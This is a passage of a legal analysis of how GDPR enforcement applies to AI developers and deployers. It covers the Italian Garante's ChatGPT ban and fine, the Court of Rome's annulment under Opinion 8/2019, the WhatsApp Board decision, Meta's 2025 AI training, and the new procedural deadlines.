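If the Irish authority has found the training unlawful, the bank cannot plausibly claim ignorance. If the Irish authority has not finished its inquiry, or never started one, the bank has to rely mainly on the laboratory's word and documents. The EDPB says that authorities should assess the lawfulness of both the developer's and the deployer's processing, but it does not say that one authority may do both. The Hesse authority can ask whether the bank checked properly, but under Article 56 the Irish authority is responsible for investigating the training itself.

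So a slow lead authority affects cases against deployers as well as the case against the developer. Until it rules on the developer, regulators in other countries lack the clearest evidence that a deployer should have known the model was developed unlawfully. They can still act, because a bank that never asked where the training data came from may have failed in its own duty, whatever the Irish authority does.

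An Irish order to erase the model would bind the laboratory but would not by itself remove the bank's copy. The laboratory might have to notify the bank of the erasure, and Hesse's data protection authority would then have to decide what the bank must do.

If the bank uses the model only through the laboratory's interface, it is still the controller for what its staff type in and for the answers it keeps. But the Board's rule about taking over a model fits this case poorly, because it concerns a deployer that acquires the model and itself processes the data in it, whereas the bank only sends questions to a model on someone else's computers. A bank might choose between a copy and an interface because of cost or confidentiality, without realising that the choice also affects how much its regulator can examine.

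### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Suppose a software company in Lyon downloads the weights of the laboratory's smaller model and builds a recruitment tool on it. The two companies have no contract beyond a standard licence.

If the small model is not anonymous, the Irish authority can investigate its publication and order the laboratory to withdraw it, but copies will remain on other people's computers. A developer will also find it harder to show that a public model is anonymous, since strangers can examine the weights for as long as they like. A licence that forbids extracting personal data helps only a little, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition and accepts contract terms only as a supplement to technical measures.

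The company in Lyon is the controller for its recruitment tool, and the French authority supervises it. The company should check the source of the training data, but it may have only what the laboratory published to rely on. It can filter the model's answers or tune the model further, but it cannot repeat the original training without the data. The company does not have the training records, so the French authority has to ask the Irish authority for them.

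Even that may be impossible if the developer has no EU office and did not aim the release at people in Europe. Article 3 might then not cover the developer, leaving deployers as the only companies answerable under the GDPR. People who run the model at home for purely personal purposes fall outside the regulation. A fault in the weights would persist in every copy, and each deployer would have to find and suppress it separately.

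### Dangers that do not involve personal data

A data protection authority can act against a model only through the model's connection with personal data, but this sometimes lets it address misuse. In one EDPB example, an organisation collects voice recordings from the web to develop a voice generator and does nothing to protect the data or limit malicious reuse. The organisation cannot rely on legitimate interest, so an authority could stop the processing partly because of what others might do with the product.

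Most questions about dangerous capabilities have no such connection to personal data. A data protection authority has no general power to test whether a model can help somebody write malware, or to forbid its release for that reason. Model security is a partial exception, because the GDPR requires companies to protect personal data. The theft of weights that contain such data could be a breach that the authority must investigate, but the theft of a model that contains no personal data would not be, even if the thief could do far more harm with it.

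The enforcement cases that Financier Worldwide describes fit this pattern. They concern facial recognition, commercial profiling, automated credit decisions and a virtual companion without adequate age checks, and in all of them companies used people's data in ways that could harm those people. As Zhou (2025) explains in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, the GDPR protects fundamental rights when somebody processes personal data, while the AI Act is a product safety law.

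This limit comes from the narrow mandate in the GDPR itself, not from the lead-authority design. The design does weaken supervision by splitting it between the developer's regulator and the deployers' regulators. If the EU transferred every GDPR power to one office in Brussels, that office could read the complaint from Hesse alongside the laboratory's training records. It would then be more likely to notice that the bank's error and the insurer's had a common cause, but it would still have no power over the malware.

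It would therefore be unfair to blame the Irish authority for failing to control dangers that the GDPR gave it no power to address. The limit also creates an awkward incentive. A developer that kept all personal data out of its training set, as data protection law encourages, would leave the authorities with no say over how it trained the model, however dangerous the result.

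## Developers with no European office, and those that open one during an investigation

A developer that offers a chatbot in Europe without an EU establishment has no lead authority, so each supervisory authority can act against it independently.

### Acting without a lead authority

Italy's supervisory authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali ("the Garante"), has done so against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, which it banned for failing to engage with the GDPR's requirements. The ban was still in place in March 2026, when the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* described DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. By June, about a dozen European authorities were investigating the company in parallel, according to the legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026).

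The measures an authority can enforce depend on what the company wants or owns in the authority's country. A ban matters to a chatbot company that wants Italian users, but a fine matters less if the company has no European office or bank account. Parallel investigations also duplicate work, since a dozen authorities are examining the same service, but none of them has to wait for one particular regulator to begin.

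### The Italian ban on ChatGPT

OpenAI had no EU office either when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It later argued that the GDPR began to apply only once people in Europe had discovered the service and started using it. In its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which ended its investigation, the Garante replied that the test is whether the company intended to offer a service, and that a free website open to the whole world showed such an intention. OpenAI's lawyers had also begun drafting GDPR documents within six weeks of the launch. The Garante applied the regulation from launch day and did not penalise OpenAI for collecting training data before then.

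On 20 March 2023, a software error let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Over about nine hours, it may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. OpenAI reported the breach to the Irish regulator on 23 March, the day before it incorporated its Irish company, and assumed the regulator would tell the other authorities.

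The Garante learned of the breach from the press. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. Because OpenAI had no lead authority, the Garante could use its ordinary power to restrict processing and did not need the GDPR's urgency procedure.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI carried out nine measures, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training and give people a way to object, including people who had never used ChatGPT. It also had to let people correct false statements about themselves, or have their data deleted if correction was technically impossible. It could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal ground for training. The remaining measures concerned age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media, whose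 content OpenAI had to agree with the Garante in advance.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had complied with the first seven. It had published a notice about training, created a form for Europeans to object or request deletion, and begun asking users their age. It chose legitimate interest as its legal basis for training. Correcting false statements remained difficult. OpenAI said it would try to fix an error through further training and, if that failed, stop the person's details from appearing in answers. It later hired Yoti to verify ages, but only for users in Italy.

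The Cross-Border Data Forum article credits the ban with forcing concrete changes to a product used by hundreds of millions of people. This seems broadly right, although OpenAI had already started on some of them. OpenAI says users could opt out of training through customer support from the day of the launch, and through an online form from February 2023. People who did not use ChatGPT had no such option until the Garante intervened. The form OpenAI added after the intervention was open to people across Europe, so one national authority changed the service well beyond its own country.

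For the information campaign, OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two Italian papers, but it did not agree the content with the Garante first. The Garante objected three days later and eventually treated the campaign as a failure to obey its order.

### The taskforce and the move to Dublin

Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states also looked into ChatGPT. The Polish investigation followed a complaint by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about biographical details that ChatGPT had made up. His complaint resembles the imaginary Warsaw teacher's, except that in 2023 the Polish authority could handle it without involving Ireland.

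With no lead authority to coordinate these cases, the European Data Protection Board set up a ChatGPT taskforce on 13 April 2023. Its members could exchange information and look for common positions, but the taskforce could not decide a case or fine anyone. Its May 2024 report contained only preliminary views. According to the Garante's summary, one was that warning users about unreliable answers helps with transparency but does not release OpenAI from its duty to keep personal data accurate.

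By then OpenAI had an establishment in Dublin. The company told the Garante that it had been preparing to open one before the breach. Fortune's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* (September 2023) reported nine vacancies at the new office, including a lawyer, a privacy programme manager and a privacy engineer. The article also noted that OpenAI would want a European headquarters because, without one, it could face privacy cases anywhere in the EU.

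On 15 February 2024, the Irish company took over as the provider of ChatGPT to users in the EEA and as the controller of their data. The same day, almost eleven months after the company was incorporated, the Irish regulator told OpenAI that it recognised the company as OpenAI's EU establishment. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) explains that registering a company does not by itself create an establishment under the GDPR.

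Olejnik doubted that the change meant much. He said in ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* that the US headquarters made the substantial decisions about design. But Dublin was OpenAI's single establishment in the EU, so the main-establishment test did not apply.

### The €15 million fine

The Garante had brought formal charges against OpenAI on 26 January 2024, twenty days before the Irish regulator's letter. It continued the case, heard the company in April and adopted its decision on 2 November. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a new six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

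The Garante accepted that Ireland was now the lead authority. But it argued that an infringement that had ended before 15 February 2024 still belonged to Italy, while one that was still going on belonged to Ireland. It divided the case accordingly:

| Issue | When the Garante considered the infringement complete | Who was to decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not identified a legal ground for training before it began processing | 30 November 2022 | Italy |
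| It had not properly informed users and non-users | 30 November 2022 | Italy |
| It had no system for checking users' ages | 30 November 2022 | Italy |
| It had not reported the breach to Italy | 23 March 2023 | Italy |
| It had not run the agreed information campaign | 15 May 2023 | Italy |
| Whether legitimate interest is a valid ground for the training | Still open | Ireland |
| Whether false answers breach the duty of accuracy | Still open | Ireland |

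The Garante considered the failures at launch serious. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and the training data could include almost any Italian with a trace on the web. The Garante considered the unreported breach minor, partly because OpenAI had told a regulator, though the wrong one. It also took account of the company's cooperation, according to a translation of its press release on the privacy site PogoWasRight. The Cross-Border Data Forum article questions whether the fine was proportionate, since it was almost as large as the €20 million penalty on Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance.

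OpenAI appealed to the Court of Rome on ten grounds (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, which it did in May.

### The rule in Opinion 8/2019

The appeal depended on which authority is competent if a company opens or moves its EU establishment during a case. The GDPR does not address this question, and the French and Swedish authorities had raised it with the Board in 2019. They suggested several points at which competence might become fixed, from the arrival of a complaint or the start of an investigation to the final decision.

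The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019) concludes that competence can move from one authority to another until an authority reaches a final decision. If a company from outside the EEA opens a main or single establishment there during a case, it gains the benefit of the one-stop-shop, and "every pending proceeding" goes to the authority of the country where that establishment is. If a company closes its last EU establishment, the lead authority loses its special role and each authority regains its full powers.

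The first authority's earlier measures remain valid, and the new lead authority can use its evidence. The new lead must also show the first authority its draft decision and consider any objections, as long as the first authority still has a stake in the case.

The Board's reasons were mainly practical. The date of a final decision is easy to establish, so there is less risk that two authorities claim the lead or that none does. The new lead authority is also better placed to enforce its decision, because the company has an office on its territory. This advantage mattered less in OpenAI's case, since it had guaranteed the full €15 million.

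The Board saw that companies might abuse the rule through forum shopping, or "forum 'hopping'". It therefore requires a company to prove that its new establishment is real and meant to last, and tells the authorities to check.

### How the Court of Rome reasoned

On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision, including the campaign. It considered only OpenAI's first ground of appeal, that the Garante was not competent, and never examined whether the company had broken the GDPR. Its argument has six steps:

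1. Article 56 makes the lead authority competent for cross-border processing, but the GDPR does not expressly cover an establishment that appears during a case.
2. Opinion 8/2019 fills this gap. It is not legislation, but courts and authorities should treat it as an authoritative guide.
3. Under the Opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision.
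4. OpenAI had a recognised single establishment in Ireland from 15 February 2024, and the Garante did not decide until November.
5. The rule makes no exception for infringements that are already over.
6. None of the GDPR's own exceptions applied. The case did not concern people in Italy alone, the fine was not an urgent temporary measure, and the Irish authority had not declined to handle the case.

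The Garante had therefore been entitled to open proceedings in January 2024, but should have sent all of them to Dublin in February.

Most of these steps are hard to dispute if one accepts the Opinion as a guide, and the Garante also relied on it. The two sides disagreed about the fifth step.

### Does the Opinion cover finished infringements?

The Garante and the court agreed that Italy was fully competent on its own territory while OpenAI had no EU establishment. The Garante then cited the Board's statement that a change of lead authority does not retroactively undo the first authority's competence. That statement gives little support for the fine, because the Board was protecting "operations already carried out". Those would include the 2023 ban and the evidence the Garante had gathered, but the fine was a new measure, adopted more than eight months after the change.

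The Garante's main premise was that the Opinion applies only to infringements that are still going on. It relied on paragraph 16, where the Board wrote that the questions before it "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". The Board used "continuing" for a single act or omission that lasts for some time, and "continuous" for a series of similar acts.

The court rightly argued that the Board would hardly have written "mainly" if it had wanted to exclude finished infringements. But the court then explained the sentence as a remark about probability, saying that a change of establishment is statistically more likely to affect a case about a long-lasting infringement. The Board itself reasoned that such a change can only be relevant if the infringements stretched "over a certain period of time". This suggests that the Board was picturing a company that moves while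 it is still breaking the rules, which is closer to the Garante's view.

The rest of the Opinion supports the court. The Board transferred every pending proceeding without distinguishing between types of infringement, and the only cut-off in its conclusion is the final decision. The alternatives that the French and Swedish authorities proposed were also all stages in a procedure, not the date on which an infringement ended.

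The Garante's premise that the five infringements were complete on particular days also has a problem. It held that the failure to inform people was complete on 30 November 2022, but when it set the fine, it described the same failure as lasting until 30 March 2023. An omission that lasts four months fits the Board's definition of a continuing infringement. The Garante could answer that the omission was over by February 2024 in any case, but the Board did not make that the test.

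This difficulty supports one of the court's other reasons. If competence depended on whether an infringement was finished, a court would have to examine the substance of the case before it knew whether the authority could bring it. That test could also split a case awkwardly between authorities, as it did here. Italy would decide whether OpenAI had identified its legal basis for training in time, and Ireland would decide whether that basis was valid.

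I would not give this point as much weight as the court did, if the choice were between the two rules in the abstract.

To determine which of them is competent, authorities already have to examine facts such as where a company makes its decisions and whether its processing substantially affects people in several countries. The date on which a company stopped doing something is often easier to establish than either of these.

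Christakis and Monga object that the court erased the distinction between finished and continuing infringements "without examining it". That is too harsh, since the court gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction. Their better argument is that competence is tied to the establishment. In paragraph 20 of the Opinion, the Board derives the lead authority's competence from an establishment that is "responsible for cross-border processing activities involved in" the alleged infringement. OpenAI's Irish company did not exist in November 2022, so it was not responsible for any processing then.

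Both versions of the GDPR's definition of cross-border processing also require an establishment in the EU. On a strict reading, the processing at ChatGPT's launch was therefore not cross-border, however many countries it reached, and Article 56 would not cover it. The Garante instead called the processing cross-border because it could affect people in several member states, and the court proceeded on the same basis.

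The argument might have served the Garante better than its reading of "mainly", but it conflicts with the Board's intention. The Board plainly meant its rule to cover companies that had no EU establishment when a case began. A court that adopted the strict reading would have to hold that the Opinion goes further than the GDPR allows, at least for conduct that ended before the establishment existed. The Court of Rome's result therefore fits the Opinion better, but it is less certain that the Board interpreted the GDPR correctly.

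Two of the court's supporting points are weaker. It noted that other authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland after February 2024. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), calls this worth more than a thousand arguments. But the transfers show only how those authorities understood the rule, or perhaps that they welcomed handing over the work. The court also cited two rulings of Italy's Court of Cassation in which the Garante's power to impose penalties depended on there being a company or stable organisation in Italy. If that were a general requirement, it is hard to see how the Garante could lawfully have opened proceedings against OpenAI.

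### Who can judge the launch of ChatGPT now?

Christakis and Monga doubt that the Irish authority can take over the competence the Garante lost. They argue that if a lead authority's competence comes from the establishment, it cannot extend to conduct that predates it. The launch period might then fall outside the competence of every authority in the EU. ADVANT Nctm instead expects that the case file "merely changes hands" and that the Irish authority will presumably deal with the allegations together with the others.

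The Opinion supports the law firm, because the Board wrote that a transferred proceeding "will continue" under the new lead authority, but it would not bind an Irish court. A company in OpenAI's position could argue in Rome that its case belonged in Dublin, and later argue in Dublin that the Irish authority had no competence over the launch. Nothing indicates that OpenAI plans to do this, but the judgment does not rule it out.

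The Garante sent the Irish regulator its files on the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers and on legitimate interest, and decided five other issues itself. It is unclear what the Irish regulator has done with those files. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, no authority other than the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period as of March 2026.

According to PPC Land, the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation in early June, a week after the judgment's full reasoning became public. No appeal appears to have become public, and ADVANT Nctm wrote on 17 June that the Italian chapter was closed "for now". The judgment comes from a single judge at first instance, so courts in other member states need not follow it. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice should settle the matter.

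### What the rule encourages

A developer can now launch in Europe without an office, deal with any temporary bans, and open an establishment before an authority reaches a final decision. ADVANT Nctm tells companies that the choice of country, and how quickly they obtain recognition there, is a "strategic lever" for managing risk. Christakis and Monga argue that if DeepSeek set up an EU establishment and had it recognised a month before one of the dozen authorities issued a fine, then under the Court of Rome's reasoning that fine and every other pending case would fail.

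The court made no finding on OpenAI's intent, according to an earlier article by PPC Land (2026), and the chronology does not settle the question. OpenAI incorporated its Irish company four days after the breach but six days before the ban, so the company cannot have been a response to the ban. A business with millions of European users also has ordinary reasons to open a European office. The trouble with the rule is that pending cases move if the establishment is real, whatever the company's motive for creating it.

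Opening an office during an investigation has limited benefits for a developer. The company has to set up a working office, not just register an address, and temporary bans still apply in the meantime. The office also gives regulators a presence in Europe to enforce against. The incentive to open one is strongest for developers that want to do business in Europe anyway and can choose when to arrive.

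The rule also changes what a national authority should do. The Garante took ten months to bring formal charges after the ban, and another nine to reach a decision. If it had finished before 15 February 2024, the fine would not have been overturned on this ground. An authority in the same position today might do better to decide the simple issues separately and early. The failure to report the breach, for instance, was complete within three days and needed little investigation. A small authority might instead decide not to start a long case that another country's authority could take over at any moment.

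The Board could reduce the problem by letting the first authority keep a case about conduct that ended before the establishment existed, if that authority had already brought formal charges. This would have saved the Italian case. It would also let a dozen authorities each finish a case about the same launch, duplicating much of the work. That duplication seems acceptable, because the cases would cover a limited period and the lead authority would handle everything after it.

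### The Canadian finding

In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had from the outset collected personal data from users without valid consent, PPC Land reports. OpenAI's Irish establishment did not affect the regulators' authority to act, because Canada is outside the one-stop-shop.

The finding concerns consent, so it does not show that OpenAI broke the GDPR, which also accepts legitimate interest as a ground for processing. But the Canadian regulators did reach a conclusion about how OpenAI had treated people's data when it launched ChatGPT. In the EU, only the Garante has done so, and a court annulled its decision without saying whether the Garante had been right about OpenAI's conduct.

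## How the lead authority and the others decide together

Articles 60 to 66 of the GDPR set out how the lead authority and the concerned authorities reach a decision. Most steps have deadlines, but the GDPR sets none for the longest one, the investigation.

### From complaint to final decision

If the teacher in Warsaw complains about her invented criminal record, the Polish authority passes the complaint to the Irish authority, which investigates. Under Article 60 the two must exchange all relevant information and try to agree. Either can ask the other for help under Article 61, and the other normally has to answer within a month. They can also investigate jointly under Article 62.

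The Irish authority then sends a draft decision to all the concerned authorities, who have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned objection". An objection must dispute either the draft's finding on whether the company broke the GDPR or the claim that the proposed measures comply with it. It must also show that the draft creates significant risks, for instance to people's rights. If nobody objects in time, the draft binds all the authorities.

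If the Irish authority accepts an objection, it sends out a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to object again. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the Board under Article 65. The Board has one month to adopt a binding decision by a two-thirds majority, and can take a second month if the matter is complex. If it still lacks that majority, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority, with the chair's vote breaking a tie. The Irish authority must then adopt its final decision within a month.

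The Irish authority addresses that decision to the developer's Dublin office. If the authorities reject the complaint instead, the Polish authority issues the rejection, so that the teacher can challenge it in a Polish court.

The Board rules only on objections to the lead authority's draft decision, so it has nothing to rule on until that draft exists. The procedure is therefore much better at correcting a bad decision than at dealing with a lead authority that fails to decide.

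### The WhatsApp case

The Irish authority opened an inquiry in December 2018 into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. The authority had received complaints from users and non-users but acted on its own initiative, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *GDPR* (2026). It sent the other authorities a draft on 24 December 2020, according to a Board statement that EFDPO, a federation of data protection officers, reposted as *EDPB adopts Art. 65 decision regarding WhatsApp Ireland* (2021).

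The draft proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. WhatsApp seems to have expected a larger fine, since BNN Bloomberg reported that the company had set aside €77.5 million the month before.

Other authorities objected to the Irish authority's list of infringements and proposed penalty, and disagreed with it about whether some of the data was personal (Cyprus Mail, 2021). The disputed data came from the phone numbers of people who did not use WhatsApp but were in a user's contacts. WhatsApp converted those numbers into shortened codes, which the Irish authority had accepted as anonymous. Regulators face a similar question when a developer argues that training has turned personal data into anonymous model weights.

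The Irish authority tried to reach a compromise but failed. It invited WhatsApp to comment on 23 April 2021 and referred the dispute to the Board on 3 June, according to the law firm Erdem & Erdem. The Board adopted its binding decision on 28 July, just under two months after the referral.

The Board sided with the objectors on the main points. It treated the codes as personal data and made the Irish authority add a finding, highlighted by GRC World Forums, that WhatsApp had not properly described the legitimate interests it relied on. It also required the fine to reflect all the infringements together, because the draft had counted only the most serious. On 2 September the Irish authority announced a fine of €225 million, four and a half times the top of its original range.

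The original case for the one-stop-shop relied on the idea that the other authorities could correct the lead, and here they did. The correction was fairly quick. The Irish authority took two years to produce a draft, while the dispute and the final decision took a little over eight months. But the Irish authority had itself chosen to open the inquiry and had chosen its subject.

### Challenging a binding decision in court

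WhatsApp sued the Board in the EU's General Court, which dismissed the action in December 2022 without considering whether the Board was right. The court held that the Board's binding decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could challenge the Irish authority's final decision in a national court.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reversed this on 10 February 2026 in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026). A company can challenge an EU act in court if the act has binding legal effects and concerns the company directly. The judges found that the Board's decision bound the Irish authority and all the concerned authorities and settled the Board's position definitively, so it was not an intermediate step. It concerned WhatsApp directly because the authorities could not change the result, in particular the finding that WhatsApp had infringed the GDPR.

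More than seven years after the Irish authority opened its inquiry, the case went back to the General Court, which now has to decide whether the Board was right.

An AI developer fined after a binding decision can now challenge the Board's part in the EU courts in Luxembourg and the lead authority's part in that authority's national courts. It has good reason to do both, because under Recital 143 of the GDPR, a company that could have challenged the Board's decision but missed the two-month deadline cannot have a national court refer the decision's validity to the Court of Justice. This will probably lead to more litigation, but an EU court's ruling on what the GDPR requires of AI training would apply in every member state, unlike an Irish court's ruling.

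### When the lead authority does not act

A concerned authority that has taken temporary measures under the urgency procedure in Article 66 can ask the Board for a binding decision if it thinks final measures are urgently needed. The Board must adopt that decision within two weeks by simple majority.

The urgency procedure has had mixed results. In 2021 Hamburg's authority temporarily banned Facebook from using the data of German WhatsApp users for its own purposes, but the Board found no urgent need for final measures and asked the Irish authority to investigate. In 2023 Norway's authority temporarily banned Meta from relying on two legal grounds for personalised advertising, and the Board told the Irish authority to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area. The main difference was that the Irish authority had found Meta's advertising unlawful before Norway acted, while the facts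 in the Hamburg case were still in dispute. The procedure therefore looks better suited to enforcing conclusions the authorities have already reached than to settling new questions, and most of the questions AI training raises are new.

The Court of Justice held in *Facebook Belgium* (C-645/19, June 2021) that an authority other than the lead can go to its own national courts over a company's cross-border processing, but only where the GDPR lets that authority act itself, and only if it follows the cooperation rules. The GDPR allows this mainly in urgent cases and in the local cases described in Article 56. Belgium's authority had sued Facebook in Brussels in 2015 for tracking people across the web. Once the GDPR applied, Facebook argued that only the Irish authority could bring such a case.

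The Court also pointed out that, under Article 61, an authority can take temporary measures without having to prove urgency if the lead authority doesn't answer its request for information within a month. The authority can't use this option if the lead authority replies promptly but then does very little.

An authority can also ask the Board for an opinion under Article 64(2) on any matter of general application or with effects in more than one country. The Board has eight weeks to answer, or fourteen if the subject is complex. The Irish authority obtained the opinion on AI models this way, and the CNIL obtained the one on main establishments. In 2024 the Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg authorities asked about platforms that make users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. The Board replied that large platforms generally do not obtain valid consent by offering this choice,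 as the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) recounts in its annual report, *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026).

An opinion lets the other authorities settle a legal question without waiting for a draft decision from the lead, but it does not order any company to stop. Where the Board calls for a case-by-case assessment, as it did on whether AI models are anonymous, the lead authority still makes that assessment.

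The remaining route is through the courts. The one-stop-shop divides work between regulators and does not bind courts, so people can sue a company in the country where they live. National law can also let consumer organisations sue without a mandate from individuals, as the Court of Justice confirmed in a German case against Meta in 2022. Under a 2020 EU directive, recognised organisations can also sue in other member states.

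### Meta's AI training in 2025

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training its AI models on Europeans' data on 27 May, which left six weeks for anyone who wanted to stop it. It planned to use what adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, and their exchanges with Meta's AI, unless they objected.

Hamburg's authority supervises Meta's German office, so it was a concerned authority. It accepted that legitimate interest could in principle justify AI training, but not on old posts. The weighing of interests takes into account what people can reasonably expect, and somebody who posted on Facebook in 2015 could not have foreseen that the post would train an AI model ten years later. According to the Hamburg authority, the Irish authority seemed to share this view until a few days before the training was due to start, when it unexpectedly accepted Meta's legal basis.

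Hamburg sent Meta a hearing letter, the step before a temporary measure, and gave it until 26 May to respond, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The measure could have stopped Meta from training on German users' older data for up to three months, according to Brandstätter (2025), in *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training*. The privacy group noyb, which was behind the first Google complaint, described an urgency procedure already under way against both Meta and the Irish authority in *Meta AI* (2025), but Hamburg said it had only prepared one.

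Meanwhile, the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia was trying to stop the training through the courts. It warned Meta on 30 April and applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction on 12 May, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. At a hearing on 22 May, the court heard Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, as an expert. It rejected the application the next day.

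The court found that legitimate interest covered the training, at least by the standard for interim proceedings. It also found that putting Facebook and Instagram data into one training set was not the kind of combining of personal data that the EU's Digital Markets Act restricts. It followed the Irish authority rather than Hamburg's on the old posts.

Lawyers disagree about the ruling. Freshfields (2025), a law firm, calls it convincing and consistent with the Board's opinion on AI models. The legal scholar Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, objects that the judges gave too much weight to a one-page press release that cited no provision of the GDPR and that the Irish authority had published the night before the hearing. Two people who attended the hearing told Pesch the judges had said they would probably have to agree with the Irish assessment. One was involved on the consumer organisation's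 side, but Pesch reports that the other, an independent observer, gave a consistent account. If they are right, the lead authority's view in effect decided the case, even though the court was not bound by it.

The ruling is weak evidence that the training was lawful. The court decided within eleven days of the application, reviewed the facts only summarily, and relied partly on statements from a Meta manager. Pesch reports that these statements lacked the formalities required for sworn evidence.

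On 27 May Hamburg dropped its plan and Meta began training. *Meta can start AI training in Germany, Hamburg data watchdog says* (Brandstätter, 2025) quotes Fuchs's explanation that a halt in Germany alone was not suitable "for resolving differing assessments for Europe as a whole". That fairly describes a temporary measure, but Hamburg could have followed it by asking the Board for a decision covering all of Europe. It would have needed a majority there, and the Irish authority had already consulted the other authorities before taking its position. Hamburg would probably have lost, and Meta could have cited the Cologne judgment against it in the meantime.

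Fuchs held to his view of the law. In Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe’s highest court*, he still said the training should stop, and he expected the Court of Justice to make the final ruling.

A Dutch foundation applied for another injunction in Schleswig on 27 June. It could apply because it was a recognised organisation from another member state, according to the judgment published by PPC Land (2025). The court rejected the application in August because the training had already begun, so the matter was no longer urgent. According to HmbBfDI, the judges indicated at the hearing that they only partly shared the Cologne court's view of the GDPR, but they left the question for a full trial.

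The Cologne court ruled before it could examine the training properly, and the Schleswig court considered that the foundation had acted too late. A full trial could still find the training unlawful, and an authority could in principle order Meta to retrain or erase a model. But Hamburg's authority concludes in its report that the data of millions of users has gone irrevocably into the model, and that the urgent proceedings made the training appear legitimate.

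### The new rules from April 2027

In response to criticism that cross-border cases are slow, the European Parliament and Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), which lawyers call the Procedural Regulation. It entered into force on 1 January 2026, but its rules on investigations cover only complaints lodged and inquiries opened after 2 April 2027, according to *GDPR Procedural Regulation* by the Irish law firm Matheson. The rules will therefore not speed up any AI investigation that is already open.

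The simplest new procedure, early resolution, covers complaints about individual rights such as access, correction or deletion. If an authority has evidence that the company has ended the alleged infringement, it can treat the complaint as settled unless the complainant objects within four weeks. In the teacher's case, the Polish authority could do this without involving the Irish authority if the developer stopped the chatbot from repeating the false criminal record. The Irish authority could still investigate whether the chatbot generates false criminal records about other people.

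Straightforward cases can go through a simple cooperation procedure, in which the lead authority skips several steps and must send out a draft decision within 12 months. Any concerned authority can block the use of this procedure by objecting within two weeks. According to the recitals, the procedure should not normally apply to cases that raise general legal questions, affect many people in several countries or overlap with other fields of law. An investigation into how a large developer trains its models would probably be unsuitable on all three grounds.

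Other cases follow the full procedure. Within three months of confirming that it is in charge, the lead authority must send the others a summary of key issues. The summary sets out the main facts, the provisions of the GDPR that the company may have broken and, where possible, the measures the lead authority is considering. The others have four weeks to comment, or six in complex cases. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of an investigation that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the Board to decide.

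This could matter a great deal for AI cases. Under the present rules, the other authorities might not learn until the draft decision that the lead examined a chatbot's privacy notice but not its training data. From 2027 they will find out within months. They will also have to raise any concerns about the scope then, because in most cases they will no longer be able to object to it once the draft arrives.

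The lead authority has 15 months to send out the draft decision, and in exceptional cases can extend this once by up to 12 months. CADE's summary of the law, *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement*, describes the deadlines as binding, but a late step remains valid. A court must take the delay into account if a complainant sues the authority for failing to handle the complaint. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline, another authority that has warned of a need to protect people can also take temporary measures without proving urgency.

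Oddly, the second consequence applies only if the lead authority extended the deadline, so an authority that simply lets the 15 months pass avoids it. Even when it applies, it comes 27 months after the lead authority took charge of the case, whereas Meta's critics had six weeks.

The rules also do not specify when the 15-month period starts for inquiries that an authority opens on its own initiative, as in the WhatsApp case, although they clearly cover such inquiries. The period runs from the lead authority's confirmation that it is competent, which it gives after receiving a complaint, and own-initiative inquiries have no such step.

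### How long a disputed case can last

The deadlines in the two regulations determine the longest a dispute can ordinarily take under the new rules. Suppose the teacher complains after April 2027, the Irish authority uses every extension, and the other authorities object to both its draft and a revised version.

| Step | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Polish authority forwards the complaint | 6 weeks |
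| The Irish authority confirms that it leads | 6 weeks |
| The Irish authority investigates and sends out a draft decision | 27 months |
| The other authorities object | 4 weeks |
| The Irish authority revises the draft | 3 months |
| The other authorities object again | 2 weeks |
| The Irish authority refers the dispute to the Board | 3 months |
| The Board checks the objections and registers the case | 4 weeks |
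| The Board hears the developer | 2 weeks |
| The Board decides | 2 months and 2 weeks |
| The Irish authority adopts its final decision | 1 month |

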